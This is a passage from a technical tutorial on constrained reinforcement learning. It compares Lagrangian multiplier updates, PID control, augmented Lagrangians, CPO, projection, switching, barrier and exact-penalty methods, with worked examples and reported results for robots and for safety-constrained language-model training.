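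The proof uses the occupancy measures from Altman's linear programme. Let $P(d)$ be the highest reward available with budget $d$. If we average the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different budgets, the result is the occupancy measure of some policy, whose reward and cost are the averages of the original two. The best reward at the average budget is therefore at least the average of the two rewards, so $P$ is concave. By a classical theorem, concavity and Slater's condition together make the duality gap zero. In the example, $P(d)=4+6d$ for budgets up to 1, and the slope of 6 is the multiplier.

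This argument depends on randomised policies. If the robot had to be deterministic, the best feasible reward would be 4. The dual function would not change, because the maximum over $p$ that defines it is always attained at $p=0$ or $p=1$, so $D^\star$ would still be 5.2 and the gap would be 1.2.

If a cost cannot be negative, setting its budget to zero violates Slater's condition. No policy can have a cost strictly below zero, so the theorem does not apply.

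A neural network cannot represent every policy, but Paternain and colleagues show that this matters little if the network is flexible enough. If it can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total error of $\epsilon$ in every state, the optimal dual value falls short of $P^\star$ by at most a constant times $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. When $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is $100\epsilon$ times the constant. They tested this on a grid with a short unsafe bridge and a longer safe one, where the agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. With exact maximisation, the gap between the dual value and $P^\star$ vanished. The gap grew when neighbouring tiles had to share action probabilities, and with very coarse sharing the agent failed to learn the task. They acknowledge that many networks used for control are not flexible enough for the result to apply, because they output only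 the mean, and sometimes the variance, of an action distribution. A language model avoids that particular restriction because it gives a separate probability to every token.

The result also assumes a single set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) considers requirements that must hold for every set in some range, as when a robot must stay within its budget on any floor from dry to wet. It gives an example where the gap is above zero, but becomes zero if the range is reduced to a single set.

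### Why the last policy may exceed the budget

Zero duality gap means that $P^\star=D^\star$, but it does not identify a policy. At $\mu=6$, always going fast still ties with the 20% mixture. The convergence theorem of Paternain and colleagues has the same limitation. It guarantees that about $|\mu_0-\mu^\star|^2/(2\eta\varepsilon)$ updates are enough to bring the dual function near its optimum, with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ plus terms for the step size and the imperfect policy search, but it does not bound the cost of the policy at the last update.

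*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a second example. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two outer regions, and as much of the rest as possible in the central region that joins them. Choosing between the available moves with equal probability solves the problem. The correct multipliers are both 1, but they make every region worth the same, so a robot that never leaves one of the outer regions earns just as much weighted reward.

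They also prove that if the update runs forever, the average cost over the whole run meets the budget with probability one, and the expected reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the optimum, where $B$ is the largest possible difference between a step's cost and the budget. With $\eta=2$ and $B=0.8$, this allows a loss of 0.64, although the cycle in the table loses nothing. The guarantee covers the sequence of policies as a whole, so the policy from any single round may not satisfy it.

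Their solution is to have the robot keep measuring its cost and updating the multiplier $\mu$ in deployment. The policy can respond to these updates because it receives $\mu$ as an extra input and trains on many values of it. In the example, the robot would go fast on every fifth trip. The method requires measuring cost reliably in deployment, which is more realistic for collisions than for harmful answers.

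A simpler alternative is to save the policies from one full cycle and pick one at random for each run. This reproduces the average cost, which averaging the network weights generally does not. An engineer can also deploy the best saved policy whose own measured cost is within budget. In the example, that policy always goes slow, which gives up 1.2 points of reward.

The KL penalty can remove the problem, because it makes the best policy for each multiplier unique. In the earlier example with $\beta=1$, that policy was the 20% mixture at $\mu=7.39$. If the robot finds its best response in every round and $\eta=2$, the distance between $\mu$ and 7.39 eventually shrinks by about a third per round. Near the solution, the update is stable only when $\eta$ is less than $12.5\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$ that limit is 1.25, so a step of 2 fails to settle.

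### Oscillation and PID control

The multiplier keeps rising as long as the cost is above the budget, so it peaks only when the cost has come back down, and by then the multiplier is too high. The policy becomes too cautious, the multiplier falls slowly, and the cost rises again. Stooke and colleagues observed this in simulated robots, with the multiplier lagging a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. The same pattern is familiar to engineers from integral control, in which a controller responds only to the sum of past errors.

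The mathematics resembles that of a spring. Write $g=J_c-d$ for the excess cost, $\theta$ for the policy's weights and dots for rates of change during training. If $\theta$ follows the gradient of the Lagrangian and $\mu$ grows at the rate $K_I\,g$, then at an active constraint

$$\ddot\theta+A\dot\theta+K_I\,g\,\nabla g=0,$$

where the matrix $A$ contains the curvature of the penalised objective. The last term pulls the policy towards the budget, and $A$ damps the motion. When the curvature is low, the policy overshoots repeatedly.

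Stooke and colleagues added damping through the multiplier. Their PID rule (proportional, integral, derivative) replaces the usual update with

$$\mu_k=\max\big(0,\ K_P\Delta_k+K_I I_k+K_D\partial_k\big),$$

$$\Delta_k=\hat J_{c,k}-d,\qquad I_k=\max(0,\ I_{k-1}+\Delta_k),\qquad \partial_k=\max(0,\ \hat J_{c,k}-\hat J_{c,k-1}).$$

The integral $I_k$ is the running total that the ordinary method uses, and setting $K_P=K_D=0$ recovers that method. The proportional term responds to the current excess and adds $K_P\nabla g\nabla g^\top$ to the damping matrix. The derivative term responds when the cost is rising, even if it is still within budget.

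For example, suppose the limit is 25, the running total is 100, and the gains are $K_I=0.01$ and $K_P=K_D=0.1$. If the cost rises from 20 to 30, the proportional, integral and derivative terms are 0.5, 1.05 and 1.0, so $\mu=2.55$. If the cost then drops to 24, $\mu$ falls to 0.94, while the integral term alone falls only from 1.05 to 1.04.

Stooke and colleagues tested the rule in Safety Gym, where robots cross an arena full of hazards to reach a goal. The ordinary update oscillated or overshot in most of the environments. Adding a proportional term removed most of the oscillation while keeping returns high over a wide range of $K_I$, and the derivative term prevented overshoot. Raising $K_I$ far enough also stopped the oscillation, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

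Other groups have had less success with PID. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after substantial tuning. In its car navigation task, PID had a lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a worse 99th percentile (83 against 64). In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute PID's remaining oscillation to lag and sensitivity to its settings. They use active disturbance rejection control, which estimates unexpected influences on a system and compensates for them. The ordinary and PID updates are special cases of this method. They report up to 74% fewer violations and up to 67% lower average cost. The reduction in violations is more informative, because an average cost well below the budget may mean that the policy has given up reward unnecessarily.

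### Spoor and colleagues' comparison with fixed multipliers

If adaptation causes oscillation, a well-chosen fixed multiplier might do better. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on four navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. An expanded version added four tasks in which simulated robots must run without exceeding a speed limit. For each task they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds and 35 million steps per run. They then trained it with the ordinary adaptive update and with a PID version, at two cost limits per task. The expanded study took 2,480 runs and about 57,000 processor-core hours.

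The best fixed multiplier varied widely between tasks and changed with the cost limit. Even a multiplier chosen through this computationally demanding search could leave the cost far from the limit. In one task with a limit of 25, training with the selected value ended at an average cost of 4.75, which the authors attributed to the smoothing of their curves.

The adaptive update matched the best fixed multiplier on two of the original tasks and beat it on the other two. Spoor and colleagues attribute the better results to the different path that training takes. A changing multiplier can let the policy learn the task under a light penalty before the penalty increases, while a fixed one applies the full penalty when the robot cannot yet do anything useful. This weakens the case for searching for the one correct multiplier, because the value that is correct for the final policy may be a poor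 choice for the thousands of updates before it.

The ordinary update often oscillated. PID reduced the oscillation but was not consistently better in reward or cost, and the best method sometimes changed when only the cost limit changed. The study used a single PID setting, with $K_P=K_I=10^{-4}$ and no derivative term, so its results are weak evidence of how a well-tuned controller would perform. They do show that PID needs tuning, which an adaptive multiplier was supposed to avoid.

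Results also varied between seeds, so a method whose average cost met the limit could still produce individual runs that exceeded it. Spoor and colleagues therefore ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

### Adding a quadratic penalty

An augmented Lagrangian puts the faster response into the policy's objective. It adds a quadratic penalty of strength $\sigma$ to the ordinary charge. For an inequality constraint, the combined objective is

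$$L_\sigma(\pi,\mu)=J_r(\pi)-\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\max\Big(0,\ \frac{\mu}{\sigma}+J_c(\pi)-d\Big)^2-\frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2}\right].$$

Its gradient equals that of an ordinary penalised reward with the multiplier $\max\big(0,\mu+\sigma(J_c(\pi)-d)\big)$. The weight on the cost therefore changes during the policy update, before $\mu$ is updated. The usual rule then updates $\mu$, with $\eta=\sigma$.

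In the fast and slow problem with $\sigma=2$ and $\mu$ starting at 1, the policy again goes fast for three rounds while $\mu$ rises to 2.6, 4.2 and then 5.8. The best response is then $p=0.3$, which raises $\mu$ to 6. At $\mu=6$ the best response is $p=0.2$, and neither value changes after that. The quadratic term has made the mixture the unique optimum. An agent that can only choose $p=0$ or $p=1$ would still cycle, so the policy must be able to change its probabilities gradually.

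In *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2023) combined this objective with PPO's clipping in a method called APPO. They proved that a finite $\sigma$ is enough for the augmented problem to have the same solutions as the constrained one, whereas a quadratic penalty without a multiplier needs an infinite weight. The penalty also starts before the constraint is violated, for example at a cost of 15 when the limit is 25, $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$. APPO increases $\sigma$ by a fixed factor whenever the violation exceeds $1/\sigma$, so the user does not have to find the right penalty strength in advance.

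On a navigation task with a cost limit of 25, APPO earned a return of 23.6, compared with 16.2 for the ordinary Lagrangian method and 11.3 for PID. All three kept their average costs within the limit. APPO's advantage was smaller or less certain elsewhere. In a similar task with a simulated car, APPO and the ordinary method both earned 28.1. Dai and colleagues stress an average improvement of 41% on their hardest task, but APPO's return there was 2.2 with a 95% confidence interval of ±2.4. The benefit is clearest in the training curves for a running task, where APPO's cost converged to the limit while the ordinary method's kept oscillating around it.

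*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) uses an augmented Lagrangian for off-policy learning, in which the policy trains on stored data from earlier policies. It reports that ordinary multiplier updates often oscillate in this setting too, and that its method met the cost limits on all the tasks tested.

### Capping and normalising the multiplier

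A large multiplier causes a separate problem, because it makes the whole policy gradient large. Stooke and colleagues divide the objective by $1+\mu$. With $u=\mu/(1+\mu)$, the gradient becomes

$$(1-u)\,\nabla J_r-u\,\nabla J_c.$$

The two weights add up to 1, and for any given $\mu$ the best policy is the same as before. With several constraints, the program divides by $1+\sum_i\mu_i$. If it stores each multiplier as $\mu_i=e^{z_i}$, the weights are the softmax of $0,z_1,\dots,z_m$. The division limits the size of the updates, but a multiplier can still grow too large. With a single constraint and $\mu=99$, the reward has a weight of only 1%.

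A cap, $\mu\le\mu_{\max}$, limits the growth, but it has to be above the correct multiplier. In the example, any cap below 6 would leave the robot permanently too fast. Dai and colleagues saw this trade-off in FOCOPS, an earlier method with capped multipliers, which avoided oscillation but had more trouble meeting its constraint.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one way to choose the cap. Its trained models update the multiplier between episodes in deployment. The researchers first tried fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and set the cap at the largest value up to which the return stayed above 75% of its unpenalised level. The caps ranged from 1 to 30 across five environments, and the average multiplier peaked at between 25% and 46% of the cap.

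The correct multiplier also depends on the reward's scale. If the robot's rewards were 100 and 40 instead of 10 and 4, the correct multiplier would be 60. With the same starting value and step size, the robot would go fast for 37 rounds before slowing down. Stooke and colleagues multiply the cost gradient by the ratio of the lengths of the two gradients, $\|\nabla J_r\|/\|\nabla J_c\|$, so that $\mu=1$ always gives reward and cost equal influence. With this change, training was almost identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

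### Optimistic updates and last-iterate convergence

All these changes aim to make the final policy usable, and most of the evidence for them is experimental. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) prove in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that under one modified update the final policy, and not only the average over training, approaches the optimum.

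The simplest saddle-point problem, $\min_y\max_x xy$, shows why the ordinary update fails. Its solution is $x=y=0$, and simultaneous gradient steps with step size $\alpha$ are $x\leftarrow x+\alpha y$ and $y\leftarrow y-\alpha x$. Each step is at right angles to the line from the current point to the solution, so it multiplies the distance to the solution by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the point spirals outwards and its distance doubles about every 140 steps.

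An optimistic method responds to a prediction of the other side's next move. Li and colleagues keep a predicted policy and multiplier, $\pi_t$ and $\mu_t$, as well as the actual ones, $\hat\pi_t$ and $\hat\mu_t$. Here $L$ includes the usual KL penalty towards the reference policy. Each round has four steps:

$$\pi_t=\arg\max_\pi\ L(\pi,\mu_{t-1})-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi_t),$$

$$\mu_t=\max\big(0,\ \hat\mu_t+\eta\,(J_c(\pi_{t-1})-d)\big),$$

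$$\hat\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_\pi\ L(\pi,\mu_t)-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi_t),$$

$$\hat\mu_{t+1}=\max\big(0,\ \hat\mu_t+\eta\,(J_c(\pi_t)-d)\big).$$

The first two steps make the predictions. The last two go back to the actual policy and multiplier and update them using those predictions. The constant $\kappa$ limits how far the policy moves in one round.

The theorem assumes Slater's condition, bounded rewards, suitable step sizes and a reference policy that gives every possible answer some minimum probability. The bound on the distance from the optimal policy and multiplier then shrinks by a constant factor each round. For a neural network with inexact updates, the final policy reaches only a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on the errors, so it may still be slightly over budget.

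In a two-action problem with step sizes of 0.6 and a weak KL penalty of $\beta=0.05$, the optimistic method converged and the ordinary one did not. Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter language model for helpfulness under a harmlessness constraint, deliberately choosing learning rates large enough to make the ordinary method unstable. The optimistic version met the constraint and scored higher on both helpfulness and safety, as judged by learned scoring models. The experiment shows that the optimistic method tolerates large learning rates better, but not that it outperforms a carefully tuned ordinary method.

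It also used a simpler algorithm than the theorem covers. It trained the policy with PPO and updated $\log\mu$ using $2g_t-g_{t-1}$ in place of the latest gradient $g_t$. This is $g_t$ plus its change since the last round. When summed over training, the changes cancel except for the most recent value, so the rule is PI control of $\log\mu$ with equal proportional and integral gains. Work in control engineering and work in game theory therefore led to nearly the same correction.

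### Choosing the settings

A large initial multiplier or learning rate can lead to low reward, and a small one to constraint violations, according to *Lagrangian Methods* in the documentation of OmniSafe, an open-source library for safe reinforcement learning. The table lists the other settings and the signs of a poor choice.

| Setting | Sign that it is too low | Sign that it is too high |
|---|---|---|
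| Initial $\mu$ | A long run of early policies over budget | Low cost and almost no progress on the task |
| Learning rate $\eta$ or $K_I$ | Slow, wide swings in cost | $\mu$ jumps between extremes and reward falls |
| Proportional gain $K_P$ | Swings continue | $\mu$ follows the noise in each batch |
| Averaging window | $\mu$ follows the noise in each batch | Late response, large overshoot and longer cycles |
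| Cap on $\mu$ | $\mu$ stays at the cap while the cost is over budget | $\mu$ grows as if there were no cap |

SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the guide to another open-source library, starts the multiplier $\mu$ at 0.001, with a learning rate of 0.035 and a cost limit of 25. Under the plain formula, an average cost of 50 would raise $\mu$ by 0.875 in one update. These settings suit robots whose costs are in the tens per episode. For a chatbot with a budget of 1% harmful answers and an actual rate of 2%, the same learning rate would raise $\mu$ by only 0.00035 per update, so an increase of 1 would take almost 3,000 updates. If the software passes the update through an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, the first step is about 0.035 whatever the size of the excess, because Adam rescales the gradient.

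The averaging window matters most when violations are rare. Averaging over 10,000 answers instead of 100 cuts the noise to a tenth, but the older answers come from outdated policies. In the greedy example, updating on the average cost of the last five rounds raises the first peak of $\mu$ from 7.4 to 9.8. The robot then goes slow for 14 rounds instead of four, and each later cycle lasts ten rounds instead of five. Larger batches from the current policy reduce the noise without this delay but require more computation per update.

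Sometimes the cost levels off above the budget while $\mu$ keeps rising. If the policy is already training almost entirely on the cost, a higher learning rate will not help. Either no policy can meet the budget, or this one cannot learn to. A useful test is to train on the cost alone and see how low it falls.

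## Enforcing the constraint without an adaptive penalty

An adaptive multiplier lags behind the cost because it depends on the costs of earlier policies. Some methods avoid this lag by computing a new multiplier at every update from the current policy alone, and others by replacing the multiplier with a fixed rule. All of them still need an estimate of how an update will change the cost, and their guarantees depend on how accurate that estimate is.

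### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy during training to stay close to its budget. Their method, CPO, starts from an exact formula for the change in cost between an old policy $\pi$ and a new one $\pi'$:

$$J_c(\pi')-J_c(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi',\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_c^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

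The average is over the states that the new policy visits, but CPO has not run that policy yet, so it uses the current policy's states instead. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this approximation has the correct value and gradient at the current policy, so it is accurate for small changes. To keep the changes small, CPO searches only a trust region, the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the current one is at most $\delta$.

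Each update solves a simplified version of the problem. Let $g_r$ and $g_c$ be the gradients of reward and cost, $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence, and $\Delta$ the change in the policy's weights. CPO treats reward and cost as straight lines in $\Delta$:

$$\max_{\Delta}\ g_r^\top\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k)-d+g_c^\top\Delta\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\Delta\le\delta.$$

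When both limits bind, the solution is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{\omega}\,H^{-1}\big(g_r-\mu_k\,g_c\big),$$

where $\omega$ sets the length of the step and $\mu_k$ is a multiplier. CPO discards $\mu_k$ after the update and computes the next one from scratch. One round goes as follows.

1. Run the policy and estimate the gradients, $H$ and the excess cost.
2. If any step inside the trust region brings the predicted cost within budget, choose the one with the highest predicted reward.
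3. If there is no such step, ignore the reward and reduce the cost as fast as the trust region allows, with $\Delta=-\sqrt{2\delta/(g_c^\top H^{-1}g_c)}\;H^{-1}g_c$.
4. If the samples show that the full step goes too far, shorten it.

Step 3 is the recovery step. Suppose the robot from the earlier example starts by going fast half the time, with a budget of 0.2, $\delta=0.01$ and exact gradients. One update cannot reach the budget, so CPO takes four recovery steps, which lower the share of fast trips to 43%, 36%, 30% and 24%. The local problem then has a solution, with the correct multiplier of 6, and the next two updates bring the share to 20.2% and 20.0%, where it stays. The first of these updates misses the budget slightly because CPO approximates the curved true cost by its tangent.

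Working with the matrix $H$ takes the most computation. For a model with 7 billion weights, $H$ would have 49 billion billion entries. CPO approximates $H^{-1}g_r$ and $H^{-1}g_c$ from repeated products of $H$ with a vector, without writing out $H$ itself. This still takes many more passes through the network than a PPO step. Achiam and colleagues used policies with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units.

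### How loose CPO's bound is

CPO's guarantee limits the error from using the old policy's states. The two policies' distributions over states differ by at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average difference in their action probabilities, and the trust region keeps that average below $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. Together with the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the exact formula, this gives

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

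where $\epsilon_c$ is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state.

Achiam and colleagues used $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.995$, which makes the last term about $5{,}600\,\epsilon_c$. With $\epsilon_c=0.01$, the bound would allow a cost 56 above the budget, while their budgets ranged from 0.1 to 10. The bound also assumes an exact solution to the original problem, but CPO solves an approximation that replaces the curves with straight lines and the true averages with samples. The practical support for CPO therefore comes from its experiments rather than from this bound.

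Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) trained a point mass, a four-legged robot and a humanoid to run in circles without leaving a safe zone. It also trained the point mass and the four-legged robot to collect apples while avoiding bombs. The rival method used the same trust region but updated a multiplier in the usual way. In the simplest tasks, CPO's cost followed the limit almost exactly, while the rival often over- or under-corrected. When the four-legged robot learned to run under the rival method, at around iteration 350, its cost jumped faster than the multiplier could rise.

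CPO needed adjustments to achieve this. In most tasks, Achiam and colleagues added an extra cost, the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state, to leave a safety margin. For the more complex robots, they also had to set the GAE parameter $\lambda$ for the cost below 1. At $\lambda=1$, the estimated cost gradient was much too large, so each step had less effect than predicted and the algorithm took unsafe steps.

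In later tests on 18 Safety Gym tasks, without the extra cost, CPO finished above the cost limit of 25 in nearly all of them. Its excess cost averaged 59% of that of unconstrained PPO, compared with less than 3% for two Lagrangian methods. CPO earned more than twice as much reward as the Lagrangian methods, but this doesn't show that it is a better constrained method, because its cost was also higher.

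### Projecting back onto the budget

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) splits the update in two. The first step improves the reward within the trust region and ignores the cost. The second finds the nearest policy that meets the budget. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) writes this second step as

$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\min_{\pi}\ D\big(\pi,\pi_{k+1/2}\big)\quad\text{subject to the predicted cost being at most }d,$$

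where $\pi_{k+1/2}$ is the policy after the reward step and $D$ is a measure of distance.

Suppose a policy has two weights. Raising either by one unit adds one unit of reward, but raising the first also adds one unit of cost. The trust region is a circle of radius 0.1, and $D$ is ordinary distance. If the cost is 0.02 below budget, CPO raises the first weight by 0.02 and the second by 0.098, for a gain of 0.118. The projection method raises both by 0.071 and then cuts the first increase back to 0.02, for a gain of 0.091.

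If the cost is instead 0.15 above budget, CPO has no feasible step and lowers the first weight by 0.1. Projection lowers that weight by 0.15 and still raises the second weight by 0.071, so it needs no separate recovery rule. However, the combined step is 0.166 long, well outside the trust region where the predictions are reliable.

### Switching between reward and cost

A simpler rule is to raise the reward while the policy is within budget and lower the cost while it isn't. Xu, Liang and Lan (2020) proved in *CRPO* that this can find the best feasible policy. Their algorithm estimates every cost at each round. If every cost is within its budget plus a small tolerance, the algorithm saves the policy and takes one step to raise the reward. Otherwise, it picks any cost above that threshold and takes one step to lower it. At the end, it returns one of the saved policies at random.

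CRPO can use any policy-gradient method for its steps, and it has no multiplier to initialise or tune. Another advantage is that it saves a policy only if that policy's own estimated cost is within the tolerance, whereas in the Lagrangian cycle in the previous section, only the average over many policies met the budget.

For a problem with finitely many states, the theorem bounds both the loss of reward and the excess cost by a constant over $\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ updates, so halving the bounds takes four times as many updates. Fitting the critics accurately enough takes roughly $T$ iterations per update. With a neural network of width $m$, there is a further error that shrinks only as $m^{-1/8}$, so halving it takes a network about 256 times as wide.

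Xu and colleagues compared CRPO with an ordinary multiplier method on two small control tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a jointed arm, each with two constraints. They tuned the multiplier's step size and used ten random seeds. CRPO's costs fell below their limits much sooner and then stayed close to them, while the multiplier method tended to enforce the limits too strictly or too loosely. They did not test PID or an augmented Lagrangian, which also respond faster than the ordinary update.

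Switching is riskier when violations are rare. Suppose a chatbot has a budget of 1% harmful answers and an actual rate of 2%. In 40% of batches of 100 answers, at most one will be harmful, and CRPO will then take a step for reward alone. A multiplier that has already risen still applies a penalty to such a batch.

### Barriers and pre-emptive penalties

A barrier discourages the policy from approaching the budget $d$. The classic form subtracts $-\tfrac1\tau\log\big(d-J_c(\pi)\big)$ from the reward. This penalty grows without limit as the cost $J_c(\pi)$ approaches $d$ and is undefined beyond that point, so training has to start from a feasible policy and can fail if one noisy update pushes the cost past $d$.

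Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, use a version that continues past the budget as a straight line. (Their method and the projection method are both abbreviated PCPO.) With $x=J_c(\pi)-d$ for the excess cost, the penalty is

$$\varphi_\tau(x)=\begin{cases}-\tfrac1\tau\log(-x) & x\le-1/\tau^2\\[2pt] \tau x+\tfrac1\tau\,(1+2\log\tau) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

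Its slope acts as the multiplier. With $\tau=10$, the slope is 1 when the cost is 0.1 below budget and 5 when it is 0.02 below. The slope reaches 10 at 0.01 below budget and stays there for all higher costs. In the fast and slow example, the robot then goes fast 18.3% of the time and earns 5.1, 0.1 less than the optimum. This loss equals $1/\tau$, the maximum for one constraint under the paper's theorem, apart from a term for an exploration bonus described below.

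A larger $\tau$ reduces the loss. The slope never exceeds $\tau$, so $\tau$ also caps the multiplier. It therefore has to be above the multiplier's correct value, which is unknown before training. With $\tau=5$, the robot always goes fast.

Yang and colleagues say that a Lagrangian penalty is zero until the policy breaks the constraint, which is true only if the multiplier starts at zero, and only until the first violation. After that, the multiplier stays positive for some time, even when the cost is back within budget. They argue more persuasively that a barrier has no lag, because it depends only on the current cost.

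They tested the method on four simulated running robots with speed limits and compared it with six other algorithms, using six random seeds. The cost limit in each task was half the cost of an unconstrained agent. Their method met the limit on average in all four tasks. The only other algorithm to do so was a penalty method called EPO, which had lower returns in every task (1,119 against 1,342 for the hopper and 2,680 against 3,747 for the half-cheetah). An earlier log-barrier method, IPO, had higher returns in two tasks but exceeded the limit in both.

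Some of the gaps are small. On the hopper, a Lagrangian method earned 1,307 ± 164 and the new method earned 1,342 ± 59, which is too close to separate them. The new method also adds an exploration bonus near the boundary, so its lead over the Lagrangian method can't be credited to the barrier alone. Like CPO, it takes second-order steps.

### A large fixed weight on the excess

The general name for the excess-only penalty described earlier is an exact penalty. With a fixed weight $w$, the objective is

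$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi)-w\,\max\big(J_c(\pi)-d,\ 0\big).$$

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues for using this form instead of a multiplier in language models. It objects that multiplier methods meet the limit only on average over training, that averaging the weights of many large models is impractical, and that the multiplier needs tuning for each prompt.

The first objection holds for the ordinary update but not for every multiplier method, since Li and colleagues proved that their optimistic update brings the final policy close to the optimum. The objection about prompts is weaker because the constraint is a single limit on the average over all prompts, so it needs only one multiplier.

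The paper claims that if rewards are at most $R_{\max}$ in absolute value and $w\ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the best policy for the penalised objective exceeds the budget by at most $\epsilon$ and gets at least as much reward as the best feasible policy. Its proof is that a policy exceeding the budget by more than $\epsilon$ would score below $R_{\max}-w\epsilon\le 0$, while the best feasible policy incurs no penalty and so scores at least 0. But that last step requires the best feasible policy's reward to be non-negative, and reward models often give negative scores. Allowing for them doubles the required weight to $2R_{\max}/\epsilon$.

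This threshold is safe but can be far too high. In the fast and slow example, it gives a weight of 1,000 for an excess of at most 0.01, although, as shown earlier, any weight above 6 is enough. The lowest weight that works is the correct multiplier, and finding that was the original problem. The paper uses a moderate weight of 20, chosen by trying several values rather than by using $R_{\max}$. With a weight of 30, every answer in the test was safe by the cost model's score, but many became much less helpful. With weights that varied between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) were still unsafe. An engineer who uses a fixed weight therefore still has to tune it.

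The limit still applies to an average, so harmless answers can offset harmful ones. The paper's cost is a probability of harm, and a limit of 0.5 on its average would allow 49% of answers to score 1 if the rest scored 0. The program applies the cost gradient at full weight or not at all, depending on each batch's average cost, so small batches make the updates noisier when the average cost is near the limit.

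The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. The paper changes both the penalty and the cost model, replacing a cost model trained on comparisons with one trained on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe. A policy was trained with each combination of penalty and cost model to separate the effects of the two changes. People then judged one answer from each policy to each of the 200 prompts in JailbreakBench, a public set of jailbreak tests.

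| Cost model | Penalty | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed, excess only | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New | Adaptive multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New | Fixed, excess only | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The full method gave unsafe answers to 17 prompts, compared with 86 for Safe RLHF. Replacing only the adaptive penalty with a fixed one raised the share of safe answers by 10.5 points with the old cost model and 20.5 with the new one. The 10.5-point gain is about twice the standard error from the number of prompts. Changing only the cost model helped slightly more, by 14 points with the adaptive penalty and 24 with the fixed one. The fixed weight of 20 may have been a stronger penalty than the adaptive one, so the table doesn't show that an adaptive penalty allowed to rise to 20 would do worse.

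The researchers also used the same penalty to choose between finished answers. For each of 80 prompts, they sampled ten answers and kept the one with the highest reward after the penalty. A human expert judged 76 of the 80 chosen answers safe, compared with 49 when Safe RLHF's model wrote the ten answers. Here the penalty applies to each answer separately, so harmless answers cannot offset a harmful one.

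### Combining a penalty with a multiplier

A fixed weight also ignores how quickly the cost responds to a change in the policy. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, keep the ordinary multiplier and add a temporary penalty whenever the cost is over budget. The total weight on the cost is

$$\mu+\frac{\alpha\,\max\big(J_c(\pi)-d,\,0\big)}{\|g_c\|^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the excess that the extra penalty aims to remove. If the cost gradient is steep, a small step is enough to return to the budget, so the extra weight is small. If it is shallow, the extra weight is large. The multiplier supplies the long-run weight, so $\alpha$ does not have to exceed an unknown threshold. The method needs only first-order gradients, and Belouadah and colleagues report faster recovery from violations than with earlier multiplier and penalty methods on navigation and running tasks.

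The table compares the main options with the adaptive multiplier.

| Method | Type of step | Cost estimates needed | Main settings | Better choice when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive multiplier | First-order | Average cost and cost advantages | Starting value and learning rate of $\mu$ | The model is large and violations during training do no damage |
| CPO | Second-order | Average cost and an accurate cost gradient | Trust-region size, safety margin | The policy is small, starts safe and should stay near its budget throughout |
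| Projection | Second-order | As for CPO | Trust-region size, distance measure | CPO would often need its recovery step |
| Switching (CRPO) | Any policy-gradient step | An average precise enough to tell which side of the budget the policy is on | Tolerance | Violations are common enough to measure and there is little time for tuning |
| Extended barrier | Second-order in Yang and colleagues' version | Distance from the budget, even when within it | $\tau$, above the correct multiplier | Staying slightly under budget is worth a small loss of reward |
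| Exact penalty | First-order | Whether the average is over budget, and cost advantages | $w$, above the correct multiplier | Earlier runs on a similar task have shown which weight works |

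## Learning a value function when the reward comes only at the end

The methods in the last two sections weigh a reward advantage against a cost advantage, and most of them estimate both with critics. A language model's critic has to learn the value of every unfinished answer from a single final score, even though an answer may be thousands of tokens long. In 2025 several teams reported that the usual method for training critics fails on long answers, but they disagree about which part of the method causes the failure.

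### Temporal-difference errors and GAE

The one-step advantage estimate from the first section, $\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$, is called the temporal-difference (TD) error. The value after the last token counts as zero. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the TD errors from step $t$ to the last step $T$ and gives the later ones less weight:

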